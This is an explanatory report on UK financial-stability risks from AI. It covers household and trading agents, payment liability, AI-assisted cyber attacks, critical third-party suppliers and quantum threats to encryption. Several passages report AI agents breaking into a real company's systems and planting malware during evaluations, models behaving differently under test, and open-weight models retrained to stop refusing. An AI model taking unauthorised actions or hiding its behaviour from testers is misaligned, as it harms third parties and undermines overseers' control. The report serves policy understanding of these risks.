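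The BIS economists wrote in January, before most of the borrowing of 2026. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS bulletin published in October, reported that a rising share of AI investment was coming from long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. Banks have not become weaker since January, so the case against a repeat of 2008 still looks sound. It is less persuasive about insurers and credit funds, which hold more AI debt than they did in January. If those lenders took heavy losses, they could stop financing ordinary companies even if every large bank remained solvent.

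## AI agents in payments and markets, and who is liable for them

A bank can run short of money even when all its borrowers repay, because its depositors can withdraw their money. AI agents could help them do this much faster. In November the FPC discussed agents that handle money for households and agents that trade for financial firms. It found that they are little used so far in the functions the financial system most depends on, but concluded that safeguards must keep pace as people and firms give agents more authority.

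### Where agents already work

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of the industry with the FCA, found that 80% of firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, describing their own practices, so the percentages are only a rough guide. They fit Andrew Bailey's comment to MPs in July that agentic trading was "more talk than actuality", according to the Treasury Committee transcript.

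Households have also been cautious. In the June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that people mostly used agents for recommendations and still made the purchase themselves. Technology companies, payment firms and shops were working to automate that last step.

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI personal assistant, in the United States. The launch added to banks' fears that such tools would move customers' savings. Within weeks, three of the largest American banks had described limits on outside AI agents, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

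| Bank | Restriction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | No outside agents in client accounts until the bank has built its own protective tools | "Rogue agents", possibly thousands of them |
| Citigroup | No outside agents logging in or making transactions, though some licensed services can still read account data | Safety of accounts and information |
| Bank of America | Limited access to deposits until the bank has rules on who is liable | A person should approve money leaving an account |

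Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* reports that banks had still detected agents inside customers' accounts, including some that tried to make transactions against the banks' policies. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that by 20 November major banks were telling customers that the customer would bear the loss if their agent made a mistake or a hacker took it over. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) names Citi, PNC and Citizens as banks that hold customers liable.

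The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists payments by AI agents as an emerging use, and the Bank of England wants the country's next retail payment system to support them.

### What a savings agent needs permission to do

Suppose a household keeps £20,000 in an account that pays 1%, while another bank pays 4%. Moving the money would earn an extra £600 a year. To do this unaided, an AI agent must be able to read the household's balances, open an account in the household's name and send payments without asking each time. An agent with read-only access could find the better rate, but the household would have to make the transfer.

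British banks already support a narrow version of this. Through open banking, which lets licensed companies connect to bank accounts, a customer can allow a company to move money between the customer's own accounts. The customer sets a maximum for each payment and each month, and does not have to approve every transfer. A savings agent would need more freedom because it would also choose where the money goes.

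The agent could follow its instructions exactly and still harm its owner. If the household asks for the best rate, the agent might earn it another £40 by picking a one-year fixed account at 4.2% over an instant-access account at 4%. If the household then needs £8,000 after three months and cannot withdraw it, borrowing that sum at 20% for the other nine months would cost £1,200. The agent might also empty the current account the day before a mortgage payment, or put more in one bank than deposit insurance covers. A company that earns commission from certain banks would have a reason to design its agent to favour them.

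The FPC therefore wants clear instructions and limits on what consumer agents may do, and continued checks that their actions match their owners' intentions and interests. The household could tell its agent to leave at least £3,000 in the current account, use only insured accounts and ask before locking money away.

How often the agent should ask for approval is harder to settle. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, which would prevent many of these errors. But an agent that needs approval for every payment does little more than a price comparison website with a payment button. Breeden thought keeping a person involved in every action was unlikely to be realistic. Requiring approval only for large or unusual payments would be a reasonable compromise for one household, but it would do little to stop many agents from moving ordinary sums at once.

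### How a better rate could drain a bank

Suppose a bank has five million customers with £10,000 each, or £50 billion in deposits, and keeps £12 billion in cash and assets it can sell quickly. A rival raises its savings rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Some of the bank's customers have agents that check rates every hour and move the whole balance to the bank offering the highest rate.

| Customers with such an agent | Deposits that leave | Cash and liquid assets left |
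|---|---|---|
| 5% | £2.5bn | £9.5bn |
| 20% | £10bn | £2bn |
| 40% | £20bn | £8bn short |

Every agent in this example has worked correctly, and every customer is slightly better off, but the agents' speed and number create a problem for the bank. Banks can lend deposits out for years because most customers ignore small differences in rates, and those who notice take weeks to act. International liquidity rules typically assume that a bank loses 5% of its most stable household deposits during a month of stress, which here would be £2.5 billion. If a fifth of customers had agents, the bank could lose four times that amount in a single morning.

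The bank could match its rival's rate, which would cost £125 million a year on £50 billion. It could also borrow from the Bank of England against its mortgages. The deposits would still be in the banking system, so the rival might lend some of them back, although it would hesitate if it thought the bank was about to fail. A sound bank would probably survive if it had a few days to arrange all this. But British bank transfers run all night and at weekends, and the FPC worries that agents would leave firms and authorities less time to act.

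Bank runs can happen quickly even without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of its deposits, mostly because they feared losing uninsured money. Deposit insurance discourages that kind of run, but it doesn't discourage an AI agent from moving money to another insured account that pays more.

The danger to bank profits is better documented than the danger of agents draining a bank, of which the FPC cited no case. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion of interest-free deposits, which make up 16% of their liabilities. Albu reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an American investment firm, calculated that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. That is close to a worst case, because customers need some of this money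 to pay bills. The potential loss still gives the banks a commercial reason to keep agents out, alongside their concern for customers' safety.

If that cheap funding disappeared gradually, banks would probably charge more for loans. Savers would gain what the banks lost, so regulators have to distinguish a danger to financial stability from ordinary competition.

### Trading agents that react alike

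Suppose 50 investment funds each own $400 million of shares in a chipmaker, and each uses an agent built on the same AI model. The chipmaker reports weak orders. All 50 agents interpret the news in the same way and sell a quarter of their funds' shares, so $5 billion of stock reaches the market within minutes. If investors normally buy $1 billion of the stock an hour, the price has to fall until it attracts more buyers.

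Human fund managers would read the same report at different times and disagree about it. Some would buy, which would slow the fall. When most agents share a model, fewer may buy. The falling price is then new information for the agents, and any agent instructed to limit losses to 5% may sell again. Unlike the hedge funds that sold to meet margin calls, these funds need not have borrowed anything.

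Experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI traders would behave like this. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) compares agents that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, with people in experimental markets. The agents gave more weight to an asset's fundamental value and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. The difference persisted when the researchers added dividend shocks and when they reran the market with experienced traders.

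This is good evidence against assuming that AI makes markets more excitable. But the agents' strategies varied less than people's, which could be dangerous if the agents all made the same mistake. An experimental asset that pays dividends is also much easier to value than a company whose profits depend on demand for AI in 2030.

Simulations by researchers at the Wharton School, an American business school, showed a different danger. 凤凰网 reports that AI programs trading with one another could gradually arrive at manipulated prices by responding repeatedly to each other's trades. The programs would not need to communicate, so a regulator who searched for messages between the firms would find none.

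BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market that the BIS is building with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Researchers will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with managers that use language models, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less similar. This could help separate the effect of a shared model from the effect of shared instructions. The difference matters because requiring firms to use different models would achieve little if the firms all gave those models the same task.

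Breeden suggested that the work could also explore safeguards, such as a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. This would give people time to find the fault, but it would also prevent a fund from selling shares to meet a margin call, and the fund might sell gilts instead. Another idea is to build public policy goals, such as market stability, into the agents' objectives. Firms would be unlikely to adopt this unless regulators required it of everyone, because a fund whose agent held back in a crash could lose money to funds whose agents sold first.

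A firm that tests its own agent thoroughly can still miss the danger, because it cannot see how other firms' agents will respond. The FPC acknowledged that firms' actions could be destabilising in combination even if each firm intended its own. It said authorities would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate, but did not propose any.

### When agents exceed their instructions

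The savings and trading agents in these examples do what their owners asked. The FPC also said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents that act against the intentions of their developers and users, alone or in groups. The Record does not name the incidents.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

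The agents were taking part in a test of hacking skills, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a savings agent would misbehave. But they got into a real company's systems, which is more useful evidence about controls. A bank cannot assume that an agent with access to payments will stay within its instructions.

The Bank of England record calls for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Breeden noted in June that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so testing before launch is not enough. A limit that the bank's payment system enforces is safer than an instruction given to the agent. If the system rejects any payment above £1,500, the agent cannot make a larger one, however it interprets its instructions.

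### Who pays for a wrong payment

British payment law depends heavily on whether the customer consented to the payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear the first £35 if someone used a lost or stolen card or security details, and the whole amount if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to show that the customer authorised the payment, and a correct password is not always enough proof.

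If the customer consented to a payment, the bank usually owes nothing, even if the payment was a mistake. Fraud is the main exception. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to a limit that was £85,000 a claim when the rules began. The sending and receiving banks share the cost equally.

These rules work best when a person decides on each payment, but someone who uses an agent may consent once to a general task and learn about the payments later.

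| What happens | Likely treatment under UK rules | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes over the agent and sends £2,000 | Unauthorised, so the bank refunds it | Whether giving the agent a password was gross negligence |
| The agent sends £2,000 despite a £1,500 limit | Could be either | Whether consent to use the agent covers payments above the limit |
| A fraudster tricks the agent into transferring £2,000 | Probably authorised | Whether the fraud rules apply if only software was deceived |
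| The agent books the wrong £2,000 holiday | Authorised, so the bank owes nothing | Whether the agent's provider must compensate the customer |

Open banking offers a partial model for dividing the cost. If a licensed company starts a payment that the customer did not authorise, the customer's bank refunds the money and can recover it from the company if the company was at fault. The customer does not have to work out whose system failed. This works less well for an unlicensed agent that logs in with the customer's own password, because the bank may have no relationship with the agent's provider.

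The company that developed the underlying model usually has a contract with the agent's provider rather than the customer, and that contract may limit the developer's liability. Product liability law in Britain mainly covers injury and damage to property. A customer who lost only money would therefore probably have to prove negligence, which would be expensive in a dispute over a £2,000 holiday.

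John Grady, a Labour MP and former lawyer, asked Bailey who would be responsible if a bank's AI agent began to cheat and lie. Bailey replied that, as he understood the law, a person who appoints a human agent is ordinarily liable for what the agent does within the agreed remit, and the agent is liable for going beyond it. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so he thought the bank using it would probably be liable for everything. He stressed that he was not a lawyer and that the point was largely untested. Grady asked him to follow up in writing.

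Bailey's reasoning gives banks a strong incentive to control their own trading agents. But if applied to households, it could make customers liable for whatever their savings agents do, because they appointed them. Payment law might override that result, but not always, as the gaps in the table show. The American banks' new terms follow much the same reasoning.

Making customers pay would encourage them to choose agents carefully, but few can judge whether an AI model is safe. Making banks pay would protect customers, but banks would probably block every outside agent. The provider is usually in the best position to prevent errors because it designs the agent and can test it. But one faulty update could affect all its users at once. If 100,000 customers each lost £2,000, the provider would owe £200 million, which a young company might not have. A rule making providers liable would therefore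 also need to require insurance or capital.

A bank could be fully liable for an AI agent that it bought from a supplier and does not understand. In the Bank and FCA survey, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' AI systems, according to 凤凰网.

### Why the FPC wants to trace each agent

The FPC said regulators and firms needed to settle accountability, liability and redress "rapidly". It also asked for traceability, meaning a way to identify which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions.

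Suppose an agent sends £2,000 when the customer believes its limit is £1,500. The bank is probably at fault if it received the limit and let the payment through. The provider probably is if the customer set the limit in its app and it never told the bank. If the customer had raised the limit to £3,000 the night before and forgotten, nobody but the customer is responsible. All three cases look the same on a bank statement. A dependable record of the agent's permissions at the time of the payment would distinguish them and spare the customer a long dispute.

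Traceability also helps contain a fault. Suppose a bank notices 50,000 unusual transfers in an hour. If each one carries an identifier for the agent and its software version, the bank can see that they all come from the same update and block only that version. Without the identifier, the transfers appear to come from 50,000 customers logging in themselves, and the bank must either let them continue or stop all customers' payments, including wages and rent.

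Such records are harder to keep when several agents share a task. A household's assistant might ask a travel agent's software to book a trip, and that software might use a third system to pay. The bank needs evidence of each time one system passed authority to another. Breeden warned that AI firms and payment systems were developing separate technical standards, which could leave agents unable to deal with one another or tie customers to one company. Separate standards would also make payments harder to trace.

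Work on new rules had begun before the November warning. In October the FCA said it planned a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). The Treasury also intends to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

### Were regulators waiting to see?

The Treasury Committee had criticised the Bank for taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for a market shock caused by AI.

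Breeden rejected the criticism in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing banks' model risk, which cover AI, and to a consortium of industry and academic experts studying how AI might spread stress between markets. The FPC had also asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and markets. Insurance Journal reported the reply in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

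Breeden agreed with the MPs in principle about stress tests but promised less than they had asked for. The letter did not commit the Bank to a separate AI stress test or give a date for one. The Bank was analysing a range of AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests, and preparing the simulations of herding that became Project Logos. A simulation of imaginary portfolio managers may show how herding starts, but it cannot show whether Barclays or a particular hedge fund would withstand it.

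The letter defended rules that apply to any technology but said the Bank was keeping that approach under review. By the end of June, Breeden was more doubtful. She told other central bankers that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that firms might need more sophisticated arrangements for accountability. When the MP Bobby Dean asked Bailey in July whether existing rules were still adequate, Bailey said big questions about agentic trading remained unanswered, starting with legal liability.

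The Bank was doing more than waiting, since it was surveying firms, building simulations and working with other authorities. But most of that work was research rather than the preparation the MPs had asked for. Autonomous agents were little used in British finance, which gave regulators some reason to study the problem first. That reason weakened in the autumn, when American banks found agents already in their customers' accounts and had to set their own terms before the law was clear.

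## Cyber attacks using AI, and dependence on shared suppliers

Criminals can use AI to attack a bank even if the bank keeps every AI agent out of its customers' accounts. The FPC judged in November that more capable models would help criminals find and exploit weaknesses faster, including weaknesses that many firms share. A flaw in software they all use, or the failure of a shared supplier, could stop payments or trading at many firms at the same time.

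### How a technical failure becomes a financial one

When one bank's payment system fails for a day, many of its customers can pay with another bank's card. The harm spreads if other banks are waiting for payments from it. Suppose Bank A is due to pay Bank B £2 billion at noon, and Bank B plans to pay Bank C with it. If Bank A cannot send the money, Bank B has to borrow £2 billion for a few hours or pay Bank C late. On a normal day it could probably borrow that much. But if a supplier's failure has stopped six banks at once, Bank B may be waiting for money from several of them while fewer lenders are able to send it any, so payments could stop even though every bank is solvent.

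Trading can stop in a similar way. A hedge fund whose systems are down may miss a margin call, and its lender cannot tell at first whether the fund has a computer problem or has run out of money.

Liz Oakes, an external member of the FPC, has warned that operational incidents can threaten financial stability as well as having an immediate effect on users. She noted that in the Bank's surveys, people who work in financial markets consistently name cyber attacks among the largest risks.

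Sharing a supplier can make each bank safer but the whole system more fragile. Suppose ten banks run their own systems, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. The chance that all ten fail on the same day is negligible. If the banks then move to a single cloud provider that fails on one day in 5,000, each bank has a fifth as many outages, but all ten stop together about once in 14 years. No bank has a reason to turn down the more reliable service, so the banks will not remove this risk on their own.

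Over 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to Araullo's *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge*. AI is adding to firms' dependence on outside suppliers. The Bank and the FCA found suppliers' AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, broadly those that matter most to a firm, according to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

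The FPC cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of the problem, but the Bank of England record doesn't give their dates or name the firms affected. Earlier failures at the same two companies caused widespread disruption without involving an attacker. On 12 June 2025, a faulty change to a system that checks customers' requests disrupted Google Cloud worldwide for several hours. On 29 October 2025, a configuration mistake at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, took many companies' websites offline, including NatWest's, though the bank's app kept working.

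### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an intruder do something the designers meant to prevent. An attacker has to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it. To fix it, the software's maker has to write a repair, called a patch, and every user has to install it. Finding and exploiting serious flaws used to require scarce expertise, which limited how many attacks criminals could mount.

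AI can do part of this work faster and against many systems at once. In July, the Bank of England said AI models were increasingly able to find and exploit flaws at greater scale and across several stages of an attack, according to MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026). On 19 November, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA warned that advanced systems could let attackers exploit a flaw within hours or days, rather than weeks or months. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the regulators also expected attackers to need less money and skill.

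Defenders can use the same abilities to search their own software for flaws and write fixes. The FPC expects AI to help them recognise when a flaw that looks minor is dangerous. For example, one flaw might reveal employees' usernames and another allow unlimited guesses at a password. Neither looks urgent alone, but together they could let an intruder in.

### The evidence from Claude Mythos Preview and official tests

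In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

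A model that is better at exploiting flaws, but no better at finding them, is still dangerous to banks. Large companies usually have a backlog of known flaws they haven't yet fixed, and an attacker who can exploit those quickly does not need to discover new ones.

According to RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules*, the three authorities said in May that the most advanced AI models already had better cyber skills than a skilled human practitioner, and worked faster and at lower cost.

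Some of the strongest evidence came from tests that went wrong. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial system* that models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In one British security test, an AI agent created fake personas and planted malware, according to a headline on the SC Media UK page *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI poses risks to financial infrastructure*. Like the Hugging Face break-in, these tests do not show how often a model would get past a bank's security staff.

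The number of attacks has also risen. The government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counted 204 nationally significant incidents in 2025, up from 89 in 2024. Firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years. However, neither count shows how many attackers used AI, and the NCSC's figure more than doubled before Mythos Preview existed.

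### The risk from open-weight models, and the case for them

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious use, close criminals' accounts and make the model refuse to help with attacks. The developer of an open-weight model gives up much of that control. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The lower running costs of open-weight models could also make sophisticated attacks affordable for more criminals.

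Open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the leading models, according to AISI evidence cited by the banking lobby group UK Finance. If so, criminals could have an open-weight equivalent of an April 2026 model between August and December of that year. Restricting a dangerous model would therefore give defenders only a few months to prepare.

One argument for open-weight models is resilience. Banks that run their own copies can keep using them if an AI provider has an outage or changes its terms, although banks using the same model would share any weakness in it. A bank can also search confidential software for flaws on its own computers, without sending the code to another company. Independent researchers can examine the model, and a small firm may be able to afford it.

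According to Wraight, the technology trade body techUK argues that sovereignty over AI depends on control and choice. Open-weight models offer a bank both. The FPC accepted that these models could bring benefits and did not propose restricting them. A British restriction would do little about copies that criminals already have, so the FPC is concentrating on making firms harder to attack.

### The time banks need to install repairs

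Suppose 40 banks use the same program and its maker publishes a patch for a serious flaw. The patch protects the banks that install it, but attackers can also use it to find the flaw. The outcome for each bank depends on whether it installs the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

| | Attackers need | Banks need | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 30 days | 20 days | None |
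| Attackers with AI | 2 days | 20 days | 18 days |
| Attackers with AI, faster patching | 2 days | 5 days | 3 days |
| Attackers with AI, automatic patching | 2 days | 1 day | None |

Banks have good reason to take time testing a patch before they install it on payment systems, because it can disrupt other software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. If all 40 banks automatically installed a faulty patch in the same hour, they would cause the simultaneous failure they were trying to prevent.

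Regulators nevertheless encourage automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which does not interrupt service. A bank could reduce the risk by updating a few less important systems first and waiting some hours before updating the rest.

AI may also increase the number of patches. If a bank can test 50 a month and its suppliers issue 80, its backlog grows by 30 a month. It then has to decide which flaws are most dangerous. The regulators want firms to search for weaknesses continuously rather than periodically, starting with internet-facing systems.

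*Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reports that security agencies told organisations in October to install updates immediately or take systems offline, while central banks monitored the threat. Taking a payment system offline keeps attackers out, but customers can't use it to pay anyone until it is back online.

Attackers probably gain more from AI than defenders do at first. They need only one unrepaired flaw, and a failed attempt does them little harm. Defenders' advantages take longer to have an effect. Defenders know their own systems, some have early access to restricted models, and a repair eliminates a flaw once every user has installed it. The largest banks should benefit soonest. A small supplier with old software could remain vulnerable for years, and so could the banks that rely on it.

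In a survey of firms by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents thought advanced AI's cyber capabilities would have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. More than 100 banks, technology companies and other firms published a letter in late August urging organisations to give their technology teams AI security tools, according to SiliconANGLE. The regulators cautioned that having such tools "does not automatically create or enhance effective cyber defence". A model may give different results each time it checks the same system, so staff still have to verify what it finds.

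### Bailey's warning to the G20

In a letter dated 28 August 2026, Andrew Bailey told the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20 group of large economies that cyber risk from advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that cross borders.

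Bailey argued that disruption could spread between countries through shared technology providers and infrastructure. Countries also differ in how well they can respond, so an attack on a weakly protected one could reach firms elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for several firms failing at once or for the failure of a shared system. He also called on governments to support the safe release of AI models, according to the Financial Stability Board (2026).

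The same letter warned of a disorderly fall in markets. A cyber attack during such a fall would be especially damaging, because funds might have the money to meet margin calls but no way to send it.

### What regulators are asking firms to do

| Measure | What it requires | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on cyber risk | Explains how existing rules apply to cyber security | Published 19 November 2026; consultation closes 26 February 2027 |
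| Incident and supplier reporting | Firms report serious incidents and give details of important suppliers | From 18 March 2027 |
| Critical third party (CTP) regime | Regulators oversee key services from designated suppliers | First four suppliers from 13 July 2026; five more designated on 17 November |
| Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum | Members share experience, with no new obligations | Since July 2026 |
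| Systemic Resilience Council | The Bank and senior industry figures co-ordinate their work | Planned, with no published start date |

The draft guidance does not add new regulations. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* that the guidance is most relevant to banks, building societies and insurers, but that regulators also want payment firms, electronic money firms and investment exchanges to use it. The FPC says its expectations focus on outcomes, so a firm can choose its own methods if it can show that they work.

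The regulators published separate advice on AI alongside the guidance. They want boards to treat cyber risk as a core business risk and to check that defences will work during an incident, not just that they look sound on paper. The advice is not binding, and the regulators are not consulting on it. That makes it easier to update as models improve, but also easier for a reluctant firm to ignore.

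The reporting rules should show regulators risks that no single firm can see. From March 2027, firms will report serious incidents through one portal and provide structured information about the outside suppliers they depend on, according to BCLP's *Cyber Resilience in Financial Services* (2026). If, for example, 18 of 30 firms named the same small company for checking customers' identities, regulators would learn that one failure could lock out customers at all 18, while each firm would know only about its own contract. Regulators would also need to know whether apparently separate suppliers use the same cloud provider.

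The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes a forum where systemically important banks and market infrastructures, such as payment systems, discuss their use of advanced AI for cyber defence with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC. The parent companies of these banks and infrastructures are headquartered in the UK. The Forum publishes some of its lessons, including an article on designing the software that controls what a model can do during security work. These lessons could help smaller firms, which have less opportunity to experiment with the most advanced models.

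The planned Systemic Resilience Council would deal with problems that firms cannot solve alone. For example, a bank's recovery plan may rely on another bank's systems, and the plan will fail if both banks' systems are down. The Bank of England is already working with the industry to identify the minimum set of payments and trades that must continue, or resume quickly, after a severe failure. It is starting with retail and wholesale payments and sterling interest-rate markets, including the settlement of gilt trades.

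The FPC also wants every firm to have credible back-ups, including copies of data that an intruder cannot alter and the ability to rebuild essential systems on empty machines. These back-ups work whether the cause is an AI-assisted attack or a configuration mistake, so they are a safer investment than defences designed for one kind of model. But firms need many of the same technical staff to install patches, introduce AI safely and replace vulnerable encryption. The FPC accepts that these tasks will compete for them and does not expect firms to prevent every disruption.

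### Suppliers that regulators now oversee

The five suppliers the Treasury designated on 17 November are BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. BlackRock runs Aladdin, a system that other investors use to manage their holdings. Bloomberg supplies market data and trading tools, Broadridge processes trades, and Bottomline and Form3 provide payments technology. In July, the Treasury had designated the first four suppliers, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

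The Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the nine suppliers. Under the CTP rules, a supplier must test how its critical services would cope with severe disruption, assess its own compliance and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025 but apply to a supplier only after it is designated, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) explains that the rules cover specific services to the financial sector, not the whole company. Banks therefore remain responsible for choosing suppliers and planning for their failure.

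The regulators are also deciding how to recover the cost of this oversight and want views by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Because the largest suppliers operate across borders, the British authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to co-ordinate with their European counterparts. Two months earlier, the European Union had designated 19 technology firms as critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026).

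### Why the regime covers only part of the AI risk

The FPC said the CTP regime would only partly address some of the risks from advanced AI. It did not explain why, but the regime's limits suggest several reasons.

None of the nine designated suppliers is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their cloud businesses, but a bank that buys directly from another developer may depend on a company outside the regime. The Treasury can designate more suppliers, though it expects the total to stay small.

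Oversight is also limited to the resilience of the services that suppliers provide to UK financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. This is well suited to a cloud outage, but less so to a model that keeps running while giving 50 banks the same bad advice about which flaw to fix first. Designation also cannot prevent an attack by a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, because the criminal has no supplier relationship with a bank.

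The regime has also been slow to develop. The FPC concluded in 2021 that, without more direct oversight, reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could increase risks to financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and the first designations took effect in July 2026. Banks could come to depend on a new AI provider in much less than five years. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA continue to assess the risks from AI providers, and the new supplier reports should help them spot such dependence earlier.

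## Quantum computing and the replacement of current encryption

Installing patches cannot protect a bank if the mathematics behind its encryption fails, because every program that uses the same method has the same weakness. The FPC discussed the possibility that someone will build a quantum computer large enough to cause this, or that AI will find a flaw first. Within a week of the Record's publication, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use.

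### How a bank and a customer agree on a secret

The simplest encryption uses one secret key to lock and unlock a message. It is fast, and banks use it for most of their data. But a new customer's phone doesn't yet share a key with the bank, and an eavesdropper could copy any key the bank sent unprotected over the internet.

Public-key cryptography solves this problem. In the Diffie–Hellman method, the phone and the bank openly agree on two numbers, such as 23 and 5. The phone picks a secret number, 3, works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The bank picks 4, works out 5⁴ = 625, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 4. The phone then raises the bank's 4 to the power of 3, which gives 64, and divides by 23 to get a remainder of 18. The bank raises the phone's 10 to the power of 4, which gives 10,000, and also gets a remainder of 18. They can now use 18 as their key,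 although neither sent it.

An eavesdropper who wants the key must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10. Mathematicians call the exponent a discrete logarithm. Finding it takes seconds with numbers this small, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and the best published methods for ordinary computers are too slow to solve those. Elliptic-curve cryptography applies the same idea to points on a curve and needs much shorter keys.

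A bank can also use public-key cryptography to prove that a message is genuine. In the RSA method, it might publish the numbers 33 and 3 and keep 7 private. To sign the message "4", it works out 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and attaches the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by working out 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Only someone who knows the private number 7 should be able to produce the 16.

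The private number is safe only while nobody can factor the public one. Someone who sees that 33 is 3 × 11 can subtract 1 from each factor, multiply the results, 2 and 10, to get 20, and then find the private number, 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. The public number in a typical real key has 617 digits.

### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to factor such numbers. His algorithm relies on a repeating pattern of remainders. For example, dividing successive powers of 10 by 33 leaves 10, 1, 10, 1 and so on, a cycle of two steps. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 10. The numbers on either side of 10 are 9, which shares the factor 3 with 33, and 11, which is the other factor.

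For a real key, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many powers at once, but reading the result gives only one answer. Shor's algorithm makes most of the unhelpful answers cancel out, so the result probably reveals the cycle's length. A similar calculation that finds discrete logarithms would also break Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography. Encryption with a single shared key is much less vulnerable, but that does not help if the attacker can recover the key from the exchange the two sides used to agree on it.

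Researchers measure the size of these machines in qubits, the quantum version of a computer's bits. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a common RSA key would take 20 million qubits. In May 2025, Gidney, who works at Google, cut that estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026, Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a common elliptic-curve key in minutes.

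Existing quantum computers are far too small to break RSA encryption. IBM's Condor chip, from 2023, has 1,121 qubits, and Google's Willow, from 2024, has 105 that make fewer errors. But better algorithms and error correction cut the estimated number of qubits needed about twentyfold in six years, so the size of current machines is a poor guide to how soon RSA could be broken.

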